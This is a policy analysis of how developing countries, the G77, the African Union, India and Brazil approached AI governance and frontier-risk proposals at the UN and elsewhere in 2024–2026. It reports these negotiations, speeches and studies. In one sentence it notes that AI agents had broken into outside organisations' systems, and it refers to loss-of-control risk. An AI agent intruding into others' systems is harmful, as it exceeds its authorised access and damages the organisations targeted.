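Governments can pace AI development without gatekeeping, so Dar's condition is a real position and not just a diplomatic way of saying no. Suppose governments stopped companies from training models above a certain capability until better safeguards existed. The limit would mainly affect the leading American and Chinese companies. A Pakistani hospital could keep using existing models, and Pakistani developers would have time to catch up. The same policy would become gatekeeping if regulators licensed only the current leaders, or if suppliers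 also withheld older models and chips. Someone designing a slowdown could try to meet Dar's condition, though it would be hard to agree on who should judge whether it had been met. Whether existing restrictions already shut countries out is a separate question.

Dar also discussed AI's risks in their own right. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he brought up misinformation and cyberattacks. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reports that he did not want AI to become part of the arms race. In November, Pakistan told the Security Council that decisions about nuclear weapons must stay under human control and that today's wars had become "proving grounds" for AI-enabled targeting, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). Pakistan has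 nuclear weapons and borders a nuclear-armed rival, so it has reasons to worry about military AI that are unrelated to development.

Pakistan is a close ally of China, and Dar backed a China-led initiative on AI cooperation in the same speech. The alliance may well explain that endorsement, but it is a weaker explanation for his openness to pacing, because China's ambassador asked for development and security to have equal weight, which is not a call to slow down.

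### The Security Council meeting

In September, France held the presidency of the Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security. It used the position to call the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). In the preceding months, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of outside organisations. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

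Four people briefed the meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the UN Scientific Panel and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what they said:

- Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats. He wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.
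- Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments.
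- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and the rest of the world. He wanted more open-source AI.

Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI and dismissed the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry. He said the companies have "told us they would slow down if they could" and that they are able to do so.

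These proposals would affect developing countries differently. Most would lose nothing under Amodei's ban, since they don't want biological weapons and have no frontier models to restrict. Licensing is closer to what worried Dar, because someone has to issue the licences. Delangue's argument was the nearest to the developing countries' own, although open models are also his company's business. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman telling the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". That is consistent with Mottley's position, though Altman did not say how much of the decision-making should happen at the UN.

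Seven of the Council's ten elected members in 2026 belonged to the G77: Bahrain, Colombia, DR Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Press coverage focused on Pakistan and DR Congo. According to Dunya News, DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology from elsewhere and should not simply receive standards they had not properly helped to write.

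France had put frontier risk on the agenda, so the meeting helps test whether the development-first narrative works mainly through the choice of topics. Pakistan talked about frontier risk, but Wagner, in the remarks Reuters reported, talked about exclusion, much as her prime minister did in the General Debate the same day. The host's agenda therefore probably has some influence on what a government says but doesn't fully determine it. Reuters may have left out anything Wagner said about loss of control, since its story was about developing countries wanting a greater say.

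The United States and China disagreed about whether countries should govern AI together. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that he also denied that rapid progress was a reason to pause. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China asked for shared global governance. Russia wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue to be based on consensus between governments.

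China's formula is easy for developing countries to like because it mentions development and requires nothing of them. The American position is harder for Barbados or South Africa to accept, since it rejects the kind of governance in which they would have a vote, but it suits Argentina and perhaps Nigeria. The two powers were also closer than they sounded in their speeches. The Center on International Cooperation notes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents, alongside the UN's own processes. A government that complains of exclusion would probably find a deal on frontier risk between the two leading AI powers more worrying than their public argument.

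### Safety at the Geneva Dialogue

The Global Dialogue in July had far wider participation, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, so a developing country helped write the Dialogue's summary.

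The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging. First, AI could help development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. Second, gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can benefit. Third, governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. Fourth, no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four points mentions frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

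The United Nations made "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" a theme of the Dialogue, together with how to make different countries' rules compatible. The recording of that session, United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, lasts almost three hours, so a lack of time doesn't explain the omission. The co-chairs were probably listing points of convergence. Governments were much more likely to agree on protecting children, and unlikely to agree on frontier risk, because the United States opposed global governance while others were asking for a slowdown.

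Some of the discussion on governance connected safety with the capacity to oversee AI. eTrade for all quotes Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research studio Digital Futures Lab in Goa, India, as calling the lack of this capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides". According to the same account, developing countries need help with evaluating systems, setting standards for what they buy and reporting incidents. This help would mostly reduce the risks of deploying AI, not the danger from frontier models developed abroad.

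### The Nordic call and the leaders who backed it

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a short appeal, available in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

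At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had backed it. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later, so one more may have joined. Five of the original 20 belong to the G77:

- Bahrain, through its foreign minister, Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani
- Kenya, through President William Ruto
- Singapore, through Prime Minister Lawrence Wong
- South Africa, through President Cyril Ramaphosa
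- the United Arab Emirates, through its foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan

Three of these countries are rich, so the support of Kenya and South Africa is better evidence of Global South positions. The presidents of Kazakhstan and Moldova and the foreign minister of Türkiye also signed, although their countries are outside the G77. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went further the next day and called for a UN convention on AI.

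Parts of the call are meant to appeal to developing countries. It says governments should strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and that every region should have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Kenya or South Africa may have asked for those lines, or the Nordic drafters may have already included them. If either African government made them a condition of its support, it settled for very little, because the text offers no money or computing power.

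India, Brazil, Nigeria, Indonesia and Pakistan were not on the first list of signatories. Britain and France were not on it either, even though France was about to chair the Security Council meeting on the same subject, so it is hard to treat a missing signature as a sign of opposition.

### Speeches set against signatures

The next table compares what eight governments asked for in September 2026 with what they had signed.

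| Government | Main demand in the quoted speeches | Bletchley 2023 | New Delhi 2026 | Nordic call, at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | No pre-emptive regulation | No | No | No |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills, affordable access | No | Yes | No |
| Barbados | Rules that every state can shape | No | No | No |
| DR Congo | A part in writing standards; a capacity fund | No | No | No |
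| India | National control of models and their use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | No surrender to "paranoia" about risk | Yes | No | No |
| Pakistan | Pacing without gatekeeping | No | No | No |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules | No | No | Yes |

(Bletchley was by invitation, so a "No" in that column does not mean that a government refused.)

The speeches were a poor guide to what governments had signed. South Africa's foreign minister talked about minerals and Africa's stake in the rules three days after his president had endorsed mandatory testing of frontier models. Judged by the speech alone, South Africa would have seemed to care about access and not much about frontier risk. Nigeria and Kenya are both lower-middle-income African countries, and both signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Yet Kenya's president backed the Nordic call in the same week that Nigeria's vice-president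 complained of paranoia. Income can't explain the difference. The two governments may see AI differently, but they also have different allies and technology industries, and signing an open letter commits a government to only slightly more than a speech does.

Mottley's position also looked different in another setting. In September she asked for every state to have a say. Two months later she co-hosted the Bridgetown summit on AI safety. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says she reported that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. The participants also proposed shared regional pools of computing chips. Barbados was not among the first supporters of the Nordic call, but Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit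 on AI Safety*. Hosting a summit takes money and officials' time, so it is better evidence of concern about safety than anything Mottley said in New York.

In Bridgetown, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so he won't be there to press them. If the talks begin, delegates will have to settle questions that the quoted speeches did not address. India would have to decide whether to let foreign inspectors examine its largest models, Kenya whether to refuse a cheap model that had failed a safety test, and Pakistan whom to trust to judge whether a slowdown had become gatekeeping.

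## What developing countries asked for and obtained in UN and BRICS texts

Diplomats negotiate UN resolutions clause by clause, so successive drafts, unlike speeches or signatures, show which demands a bloc kept and which it dropped. The 2025 resolution that created the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue is the best documented, because the UN published the drafts and the G77 published its demands.

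### The American resolution and the Global Digital Compact

The United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, counts more than 120 co-sponsors. Both the resolution's title and its text link "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to sustainable development. The text describes badly designed or misused AI as a danger to the Sustainable Development Goals because such AI could widen digital divides and entrench bias. The resolution is not binding and covers only non-military AI.

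Less than five months after Bletchley, the leading AI power was also describing risk in terms of development. This probably helped attract co-sponsors, but the safety language they supported was mild and included none of Bletchley's warnings about catastrophe. China followed in July 2024 with its own resolution, 78/311, on capacity-building.

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy. Governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI with balanced geographic representation and a global dialogue on AI governance. They also asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for capacity-building, a request that the UN's *Objective 5.9* reproduces. They left open who would choose the experts, what the dialogue would produce and who would pay. Governments settled those questions in negotiations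 from January to August 2025.

### The G77's demands

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks and wrote the drafts. Iraq delivered the G77's public statements, and Kenya negotiated for it. The bloc's opening position, in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) of 17 January, was mainly about the digital divide and did not mention AI's risks.

In its statement of 19 February, the G77 proposed that the Panel study opportunities, risks and governance. It suggested five topics under opportunities, two under governance and only one under risks, "Potential risks of emerging systems", though it said the list was incomplete. Two of the topics under opportunities were surveying current AI capabilities and identifying breakthroughs, which anyone worried about frontier AI would also want the Panel to do.

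The main demand was for government control of the Panel. The G77 wanted it to resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states to manage the work, and working groups staffed by independent scientists. In its statement of 14 March, the G77 defended this structure as a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility".

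A good argument for that balance is that governments find it harder to dismiss a report if they helped choose its questions. But it also slows the process. Tony Oweke, the bloc's former representative, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each round of assessments, and its biodiversity counterpart takes three. The G77 was also asking for annual reports and quarterly digests, which would have been hard to produce if governments had to approve them. A plenary would also have included the United States and China, and either might have tried to soften findings about its own companies' models.

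Oweke recalls the bloc arguing for only a "tenuous link" between governments and the Panel, and a bigger role in nominating experts. The bloc had asked for much more in its February and March statements, so he is probably describing a later, weaker version of the demand. He writes that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

### How the drafts changed

The co-facilitators started from the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February. Under this outline, the Panel would have scanned for future developments, given early warnings about fast-moving technologies and started research on gaps in capacity-building. The G77 did not publicly object to early warnings, though it objected to several other parts of the paper, including a committee to select the experts.

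The first full draft, or zero draft, came out on 19 March without the early warnings. It proposed a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 elected by the Assembly. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduces the clause that divided the 40 seats equally among the UN's five regional groups, giving each eight. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean would together have held 24. African states would have had a fifth of the seats, although they make up more than a quarter of the UN's members.

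Governments reviewed this draft five times in April and May, according to the timetable in the UN's *Pacto Digital Global*. The first revision, on 15 May, came closest to what the G77 wanted. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) explains that this revision would have created a Plenary on AI under the General Assembly, meeting twice a year. The Plenary would have commented on the Panel's work and elected half of the 20-member committee that would appoint the experts. Under the same draft, the Assembly would also have adopted a declaration on AI governance when the Dialogue met in New York.

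The UN's second revision (2025), issued less than three weeks later, dropped the Plenary, the appointment committee and the planned declaration. Under it, the Secretary-General would propose all 40 experts and the Assembly would appoint them. The revision also cut the Dialogue's theme on capacity to two words, "capacity gaps". Developing countries were dissatisfied, and so was the civil-society group Global Partners Digital, whose *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that the new bodies might fail to support human rights and transparency.

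On 24 June, the UN's third revision (2025) restored much of the G77's preferred wording. Capacity-building became a full theme that included access to applications, high-performance computing and skills. The drafters also restored the Compact's promise of balanced geographic representation, but not the Plenary. In a separate new paragraph, they told UN agencies to help with capacity-building.

The last changes were about nominations and the Dialogue's results. The UN's fourth revision (2025), of 17 July, dropped the mention of nominations by member states but had governments negotiate a declaration on AI governance. The final text restored the nominations, which would receive "due consideration", and reduced the declaration to consultations on "common understandings".

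| Subject | What the G77 asked for | What it obtained | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the Panel | A plenary of governments and an elected bureau | Up to two discussions a year between the Assembly and the Panel's co-chairs | The plenary and the elected bureau |
| Choice of experts | Nomination and election of the bureau by states; no selection committee | "Due consideration" for states' nominations; appointment by the Assembly | Election of the Panel's leaders by states |
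| Regional balance | Fair representation at all levels | Balanced representation; one co-chair from a developing country; at most two experts of any nationality | Little, though there are no regional quotas |
| Research | Power to commission studies, especially for developing countries | Assessments of existing research | Commissioned studies |
| Capacity-building | Fellowships or training through the Panel | A full theme of the Dialogue and a request to UN agencies for help | Fellowships and training |
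| Participation | Measures to help developing countries take part; open accounts | An appeal for voluntary contributions, made public, including for travel | Any guaranteed money |
| Results of the Dialogue | Policy recommendations and shared frameworks | A co-chairs' summary, then consultations on common understandings in 2027 | A commitment to produce recommendations |
| Format of the Dialogue | Separate tracks for governments and others; no yearly change of place | A joint plenary with a high-level segment for governments; Geneva and New York in turn | The separate track and the fixed location |

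The G77 got most of the wording it wanted on capacity-building but lost most of its institutional demands. This looks like a trade, and the order of the drafts supports that, since the capacity-building language returned after the Plenary had been dropped. In a statement on 26 August, the day the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, the G77 said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but would not compromise on its priorities, "first and foremost" capacity-building. However, no public record shows that negotiators exchanged one for the other, and other governments may have supported the capacity-building language for their own reasons.

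The wording the G77 won also committed other countries to little new spending. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Secretary-General to support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue "within existing resources", and leaves travel funding dependent on donors. In April 2026, three months before the first Dialogue, the G77 again asked for travel support.

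### Policy advice and military AI

The resolution limits the Panel to reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the second revision introduced this limit. In principle, the Panel can report that testing before release finds dangerous behaviour, but it can't tell governments to require such tests.

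This was probably not much of a defeat for the G77, because the IPCC works under almost the same rule and the bloc had cited it as a model. The Panel has also interpreted the rule loosely, telling countries directly in its November 2026 brief what kinds of system to build.

The Panel's restriction to existing research matters more, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models. A panel that can't commission studies depends on what those companies and outside testers choose to publish. The G77 had asked for commissioned studies mainly to fill gaps in research about developing countries, but the Panel could also have used them to study frontier risk. ICC, representing business, instead asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not conduct new research, and proposed deleting a reference to "model biases". The final text matches ICC's position on both points, but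 this doesn't show that its lobbying succeeded, since some governments may have wanted the same changes.

The exclusion of military AI became stricter with each draft. The second revision noted only that the Compact dealt with non-military matters. The third limited the resolution itself to non-military AI, and the fourth applied the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue as well. The G77 did not ask for this in its statements from January to March. Every state with an advanced military had a reason to want it, and some of those states belong to the G77.

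The exclusion of military uses rules out autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting. It leaves most of the frontier-risk agenda in place, including non-military risks such as a criminal using a commercial model to attack a hospital or a company losing control of its own system. The exclusion matters more to a government such as Pakistan's, which worries about AI in war. It has to raise that concern in the Security Council or in separate UN talks on military AI, without evidence from the Panel.

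### The vote on the Panel's members

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on AI, without a vote. On the same morning, according to the UN, the United States forced a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against. It could easily have objected to the AI resolution as well, but did not.

By 12 February 2026 the United States had decided to object, and it asked for a recorded vote when the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts came before the Assembly. The list passed by 117 to two. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN (2026), and urged the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic competition. According to AP (2026), the US also did not want to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments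 might influence, and it considered the selection of the experts "non-transparent". Guterres said the 40 were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN bodies.

Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom it accused of close links to Russian state institutions. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. Both countries belong to the G77 but did not follow its common position. The bloc's spokesperson had just endorsed the list and regretted that there was a vote.

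European governments that had opposed the G77's plenary voted for the experts, along with China, Russia and many developing countries, so the vote did not divide rich countries from poor ones. Both sides made arguments about growth. The United States said UN involvement could hold technology back, while Uruguay, speaking for the G77, said scientific advice would help poorer countries "seize opportunities, manage risks" and become more independent in technology.

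The G77 welcomed the experts' geographical spread. Two are American and two Chinese, and the co-chairs are Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Governments broadly agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, but this has been harder to achieve. Oweke counts four experts whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

### The fund for capacity-building

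A fund would test richer states' commitment to capacity-building better than any resolution clause, because it needs contributions. The UN's High-level Advisory Body proposed a Global Fund for AI in 2024. The Compact turned this into a request for financing options, which the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General* set out. The aim is for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* (2025).

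The UN marks the Compact's financing milestone as "Completed", but meeting it required only the delivery of the report and no contributions. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres named a target of $3 billion for the fund. Split evenly among the G77's 134 members, that would be about $22 million each, enough for training programmes and some shared computing time but far too little for a large data centre. The fund was still a proposal when DR Congo's prime minister backed it in September 2026, two years after the Advisory Body suggested it.

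The G77's bargain looks poor so far. The group gave up a share of control over the Panel and kept its language on capacity, but that language has not yet led to a fund.

### The BRICS statement

In July 2025, during the UN talks, the BRICS leaders issued their own statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. Like the G77, they wanted a central role for the UN, and access to the technology and capacity-building for developing countries. They also wanted governance to reduce AI's risks, but in a way that followed national laws and respected state sovereignty. That condition would let Russia or China reject foreign inspection of its models, and suits India's claim to shape its own AI ecosystem.

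BRICS leaders also favoured open-source cooperation. In resolution 79/325, open-source software, open data and open models are one of the Dialogue's seven themes. The theme entered the UN draft in June, before the Rio summit, so it can't have come from the leaders' statement. The G77 had not asked for it in its statements from January to March, though some members may have raised it in the closed negotiations.

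Open models are attractive to a country that can't afford to train its own or fears that a supplier might cut it off. They are also where widening access conflicts most directly with limiting frontier risk, because once a developer has published a model, no one can recall it and users can remove its safeguards. The UN text lists open models as something to develop and doesn't mention this conflict.

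### Whether the emphasis on development blocked risk language

Little in the drafts suggests that developing countries kept risk out. Every version included assessing risks in the Panel's job. From the second revision onwards, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI was the first theme of the Dialogue, ahead of capacity. The text lost early warnings, the assessment of capabilities and the reference to model biases, but the G77 had not publicly asked for any of these deletions, and its own list of topics included capabilities and the risks of emerging systems.

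The bloc had more influence on the Dialogue's purpose. In March 2025 it insisted that both bodies should "maintain its focus in the area of sustainable development". In the final text, governments hold the Dialogue so that AI can contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and help close digital divides, and all seven themes come under that purpose. This closely fits the development-first narrative, because delegates can still raise loss of control under the safety theme, but in a meeting whose official purpose is development.

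It remains unclear whether offers of development would persuade developing countries to support frontier-risk measures. Development language probably attracted co-sponsors to a mild safety resolution in 2024, and capacity provisions probably helped bring the G77 to consensus in 2025. But neither resolution required anyone to test a frontier model, report an incident or slow AI development. The G77 was bargaining over who would control a panel and a meeting, so the talks can't show what it would want in return for accepting limits on frontier AI.

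Kenya's record suggests that the bloc's common text may understate what some of its members would accept. Kenyan diplomats spent eight months negotiating for a group that put capacity-building first. A year later, President Ruto signed the Nordic call, endorsing mandatory testing of frontier models. AI had become more capable in the meantime, which may explain part of the change. But Ruto was speaking only for Kenya and did not need wording that 133 other governments could accept.

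## AI strategies and laws in the African Union, India and Brazil

Governments write strategies, budgets and laws mainly for people at home, and budgets and laws commit them to action. If the development-first narrative shapes policy as well as speeches, these documents should also put growth ahead of risk. The African Union, India and Brazil all stress development when they talk about AI abroad, but they have chosen very different instruments at home. The African Union has a continental strategy with no legal force, India has voluntary guidelines, and Brazil has a bill with fines.

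### The African Union's strategy and the Kigali declaration

The AU's Executive Council, where member states' foreign ministers sit, endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy, subtitled *Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity*, runs until 2030 and covers five areas: using AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. One of the five is therefore about risk, while the other four are mostly about getting more AI. Smart Africa, an alliance of 32 heads of state, had struck a similar balance in a 2021 blueprint. According to *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by MP-IDSA, a think tank funded by India's defence ministry, the blueprint focused on infrastructure, skills and moving technology from the laboratory to the market. Its proposals on regulation concerned data privacy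 and intellectual property.

About fifty African governments backed the Africa Declaration on AI at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. It is essentially an investment plan, with commitments on talent, data, computing power and markets, and it treats safety as a general principle. The governments also announced an Africa AI Council and a fund that aims to raise $60 billion from public, private and philanthropic sources. That target is 20 times what Guterres later sought for the UN's fund.

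Both documents devote little space to severe risk. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have since called for a regional safety taskforce under the new council, which suggests that the governments had not planned one. Neither document is binding. The AU normally needs a treaty to make binding rules, and its convention on cybersecurity and data protection took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force.

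### Thirteen African strategies and 35 statements

The fullest comparison of African policies is a study from July 2026, Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* They collected 35 speeches, press releases and other statements about AI, issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African governments and the AU. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the AU. (Their introduction gives twelve countries, but their list has 13.)

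Iluobe and Selvan read each text in full and rated it. They had considered having software sort the texts by topic, but decided that the texts were too few and too varied in length, language and type. For the strategies, they judged the tone (enthusiastic, cautious, or "instrumental", meaning that AI is a tool to be managed), the emphasis on development, the prominence of safety and risk, and how specific the plans were. They also sorted governments by their statements into "Development Champions", "Strategic Balancers" and "Governance Advocates".

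The study gives ratings and does not count how often each theme occurs. Emphasis on development was high in all 14 strategies, and in the statements of every government except Morocco's, where it was medium. The ratings for safety varied far more:

| Safety rating | Strategies | Speeches and other statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
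| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to AI safety. That is fair relative to development, but eight of the 14 strategies rate medium or better on safety. The table also casts doubt on the idea that a focus on development crowds out attention to risk. Every strategy has the same high rating for development, so that rating cannot explain why Nigeria's scores high on safety and Senegal's scores low. The difference must have another cause, perhaps the capacity of the ministry, the drafters' advisers or a recent scandal.

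Nine countries and the AU appear in both columns. Four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) rate lower on safety in their statements than in their strategies, and only South Africa rates higher. So African governments sound somewhat more development-first in speeches than on paper. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose strategy rates medium-high on safety but whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks, yet its vice-president told the UN in September 2026 that the country would not surrender to "paranoia". The type of document may explain part of the gap, since a long strategy has room for a chapter on risk and a short speech doesn't. Iluobe and Selvan also warn that strategies tend to promise more than governments can soon deliver.

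When these documents do discuss safety, they mostly cover disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks. They found almost no sustained discussion of "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

This finding matters most for frontier risk but is the least documented. The published ratings combine proximate and structural risks in a single column, so readers have to trust the two researchers' overall impression. Their categories also don't match the frontier-risk agenda, because cybercrime counts as proximate and weapons misuse does not clearly belong to either group. They list dependence on foreign technology among the neglected structural risks, although African ministers often complain about it.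 Kenya's strategy names "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems, which sound structural, but the study cites it as an example of attention to proximate risk. The claim that African strategies rarely discuss loss of control is therefore easier to believe than the claim that they neglect dependence.

The sample is also small, with thirty-five statements from eleven sources, or about three each. All come from occasions where AI was the main subject, and Iluobe and Selvan left out some material that they could not translate. They do not report whether they rated the texts separately and then compared results. Some ratings also fit poorly with their commentary, which groups South Africa with the governments most concerned about governance and Ethiopia with those focused on adoption, although Ethiopia's strategy has the higher safety rating. Most African countries have no AI strategy,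 so the study covers the continent's most active governments. Iluobe and Selvan expect the rest to pay even less attention to safety.

Iluobe and Selvan offer a convincing explanation for the focus on proximate risks, and it barely depends on the development-first narrative. Disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims, fit existing laws, and often hurt politicians directly, as when someone circulates a fake recording of a candidate. Loss of control has none of these features. Politicians in rich countries face the same incentives. Iluobe and Selvan also think that optimism about growth affects which problems officials think need governance at all, but this can't be tested because every government in the sample is optimistic.

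Segun and colleagues, mostly researchers at African institutions, take a broader view of safety that includes severe risks. They found that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. African countries have teams that respond to computer security incidents, but none had a dedicated AI safety institute. They propose:

1. policy that puts first the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms
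2. an African AI safety institute
3. public education about AI
4. an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
5. a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security

The plan would cost far less than $60 billion, and its language tests would serve both agendas. But the first and third points concern deployment risk. An institute that tests finished models could warn African governments about a dangerous one but could not stop its developer from releasing it.

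### India's guidelines and its safety institute

India's 2018 national strategy, under the slogan "AI for All", named health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport as the areas where AI could help most. Narendra Modi kept to this approach when he co-chaired the Paris summit. According to MP-IDSA's summary of his remarks, he said that governance should encourage innovation as well as manage risk, and that the Global South should have fair access.

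India's electronics and IT ministry turned this approach into policy in its AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025. One of the seven principles is "innovation over restraint", which means that responsible innovation takes priority over caution, other things being equal. The drafting committee decided that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being. It argued that existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights already cover many harms, that AI changes too quickly for a detailed statute, and that officials should first collect evidence of harm in India.

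Waiting for evidence is sensible for most deployment risks. If a lender's software rejects too many women, regulators can find the pattern and correct it. Waiting is much harder to justify for a large cyberattack or an engineered disease, because the first good evidence might be the disaster itself. But a binding Indian law would not have helped much with those risks either, since companies train nearly all frontier models outside India. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling the models in India, and the market is big enough that some companies would probably comply.

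The guidelines do cover severe risks, including loss of control and threats to national security. Neither appears in the New Delhi declaration, which followed three months later. India's domestic policy therefore paid more attention to frontier risk than the declaration it negotiated as summit host. This supports the earlier conclusion that the search for signatures strongly influenced the declaration's wording.

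India prefers voluntary measures, but it also has some binding rules on AI. In February 2026 the government required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. These rules address deepfakes and do not cover how developers test their models.

In January 2025, India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities and other research bodies around a small centre. The institute is meant to develop tests, standards and tools that suit Indian languages and data, and it can't license a model or block its release. According to MP-IDSA's list, India was not among the countries that agreed in Seoul to set up an international network of safety institutes.

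The institute belongs to the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion. Computing power received 45.6 billion rupees of this, while Safe and Trusted AI received 205 million (about $2.5 million, or 0.2% of the total), which also had to cover projects on deepfake detection and bias. MP-IDSA reports that Britain's institute and its partners put £8.5 million into a single grant programme on systemic AI safety, more than four times the entire Safe and Trusted AI budget.

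The percentage exaggerates the imbalance because chips are expensive and tests are fairly cheap. The absolute sum is more informative. Half a million dollars a year could pay for a few research projects but not for a team able to examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Unless India has since added a lot of money, its spending matches its speeches more closely than the list of risks in its guidelines does.

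### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil has promoted AI for development while moving to regulate it, which makes it a good test of the claim that development-first governments avoid regulation. As G20 host in 2024, it made using AI for inclusive, sustainable development and to reduce inequality a priority for the group's digital ministers. That July, the government announced a plan to invest 23 billion reais in AI by 2028. Three weeks after the G20 leaders met in Rio de Janeiro, the Senate passed bill PL 2338/2023, which would create binding rules for AI in Brazil.

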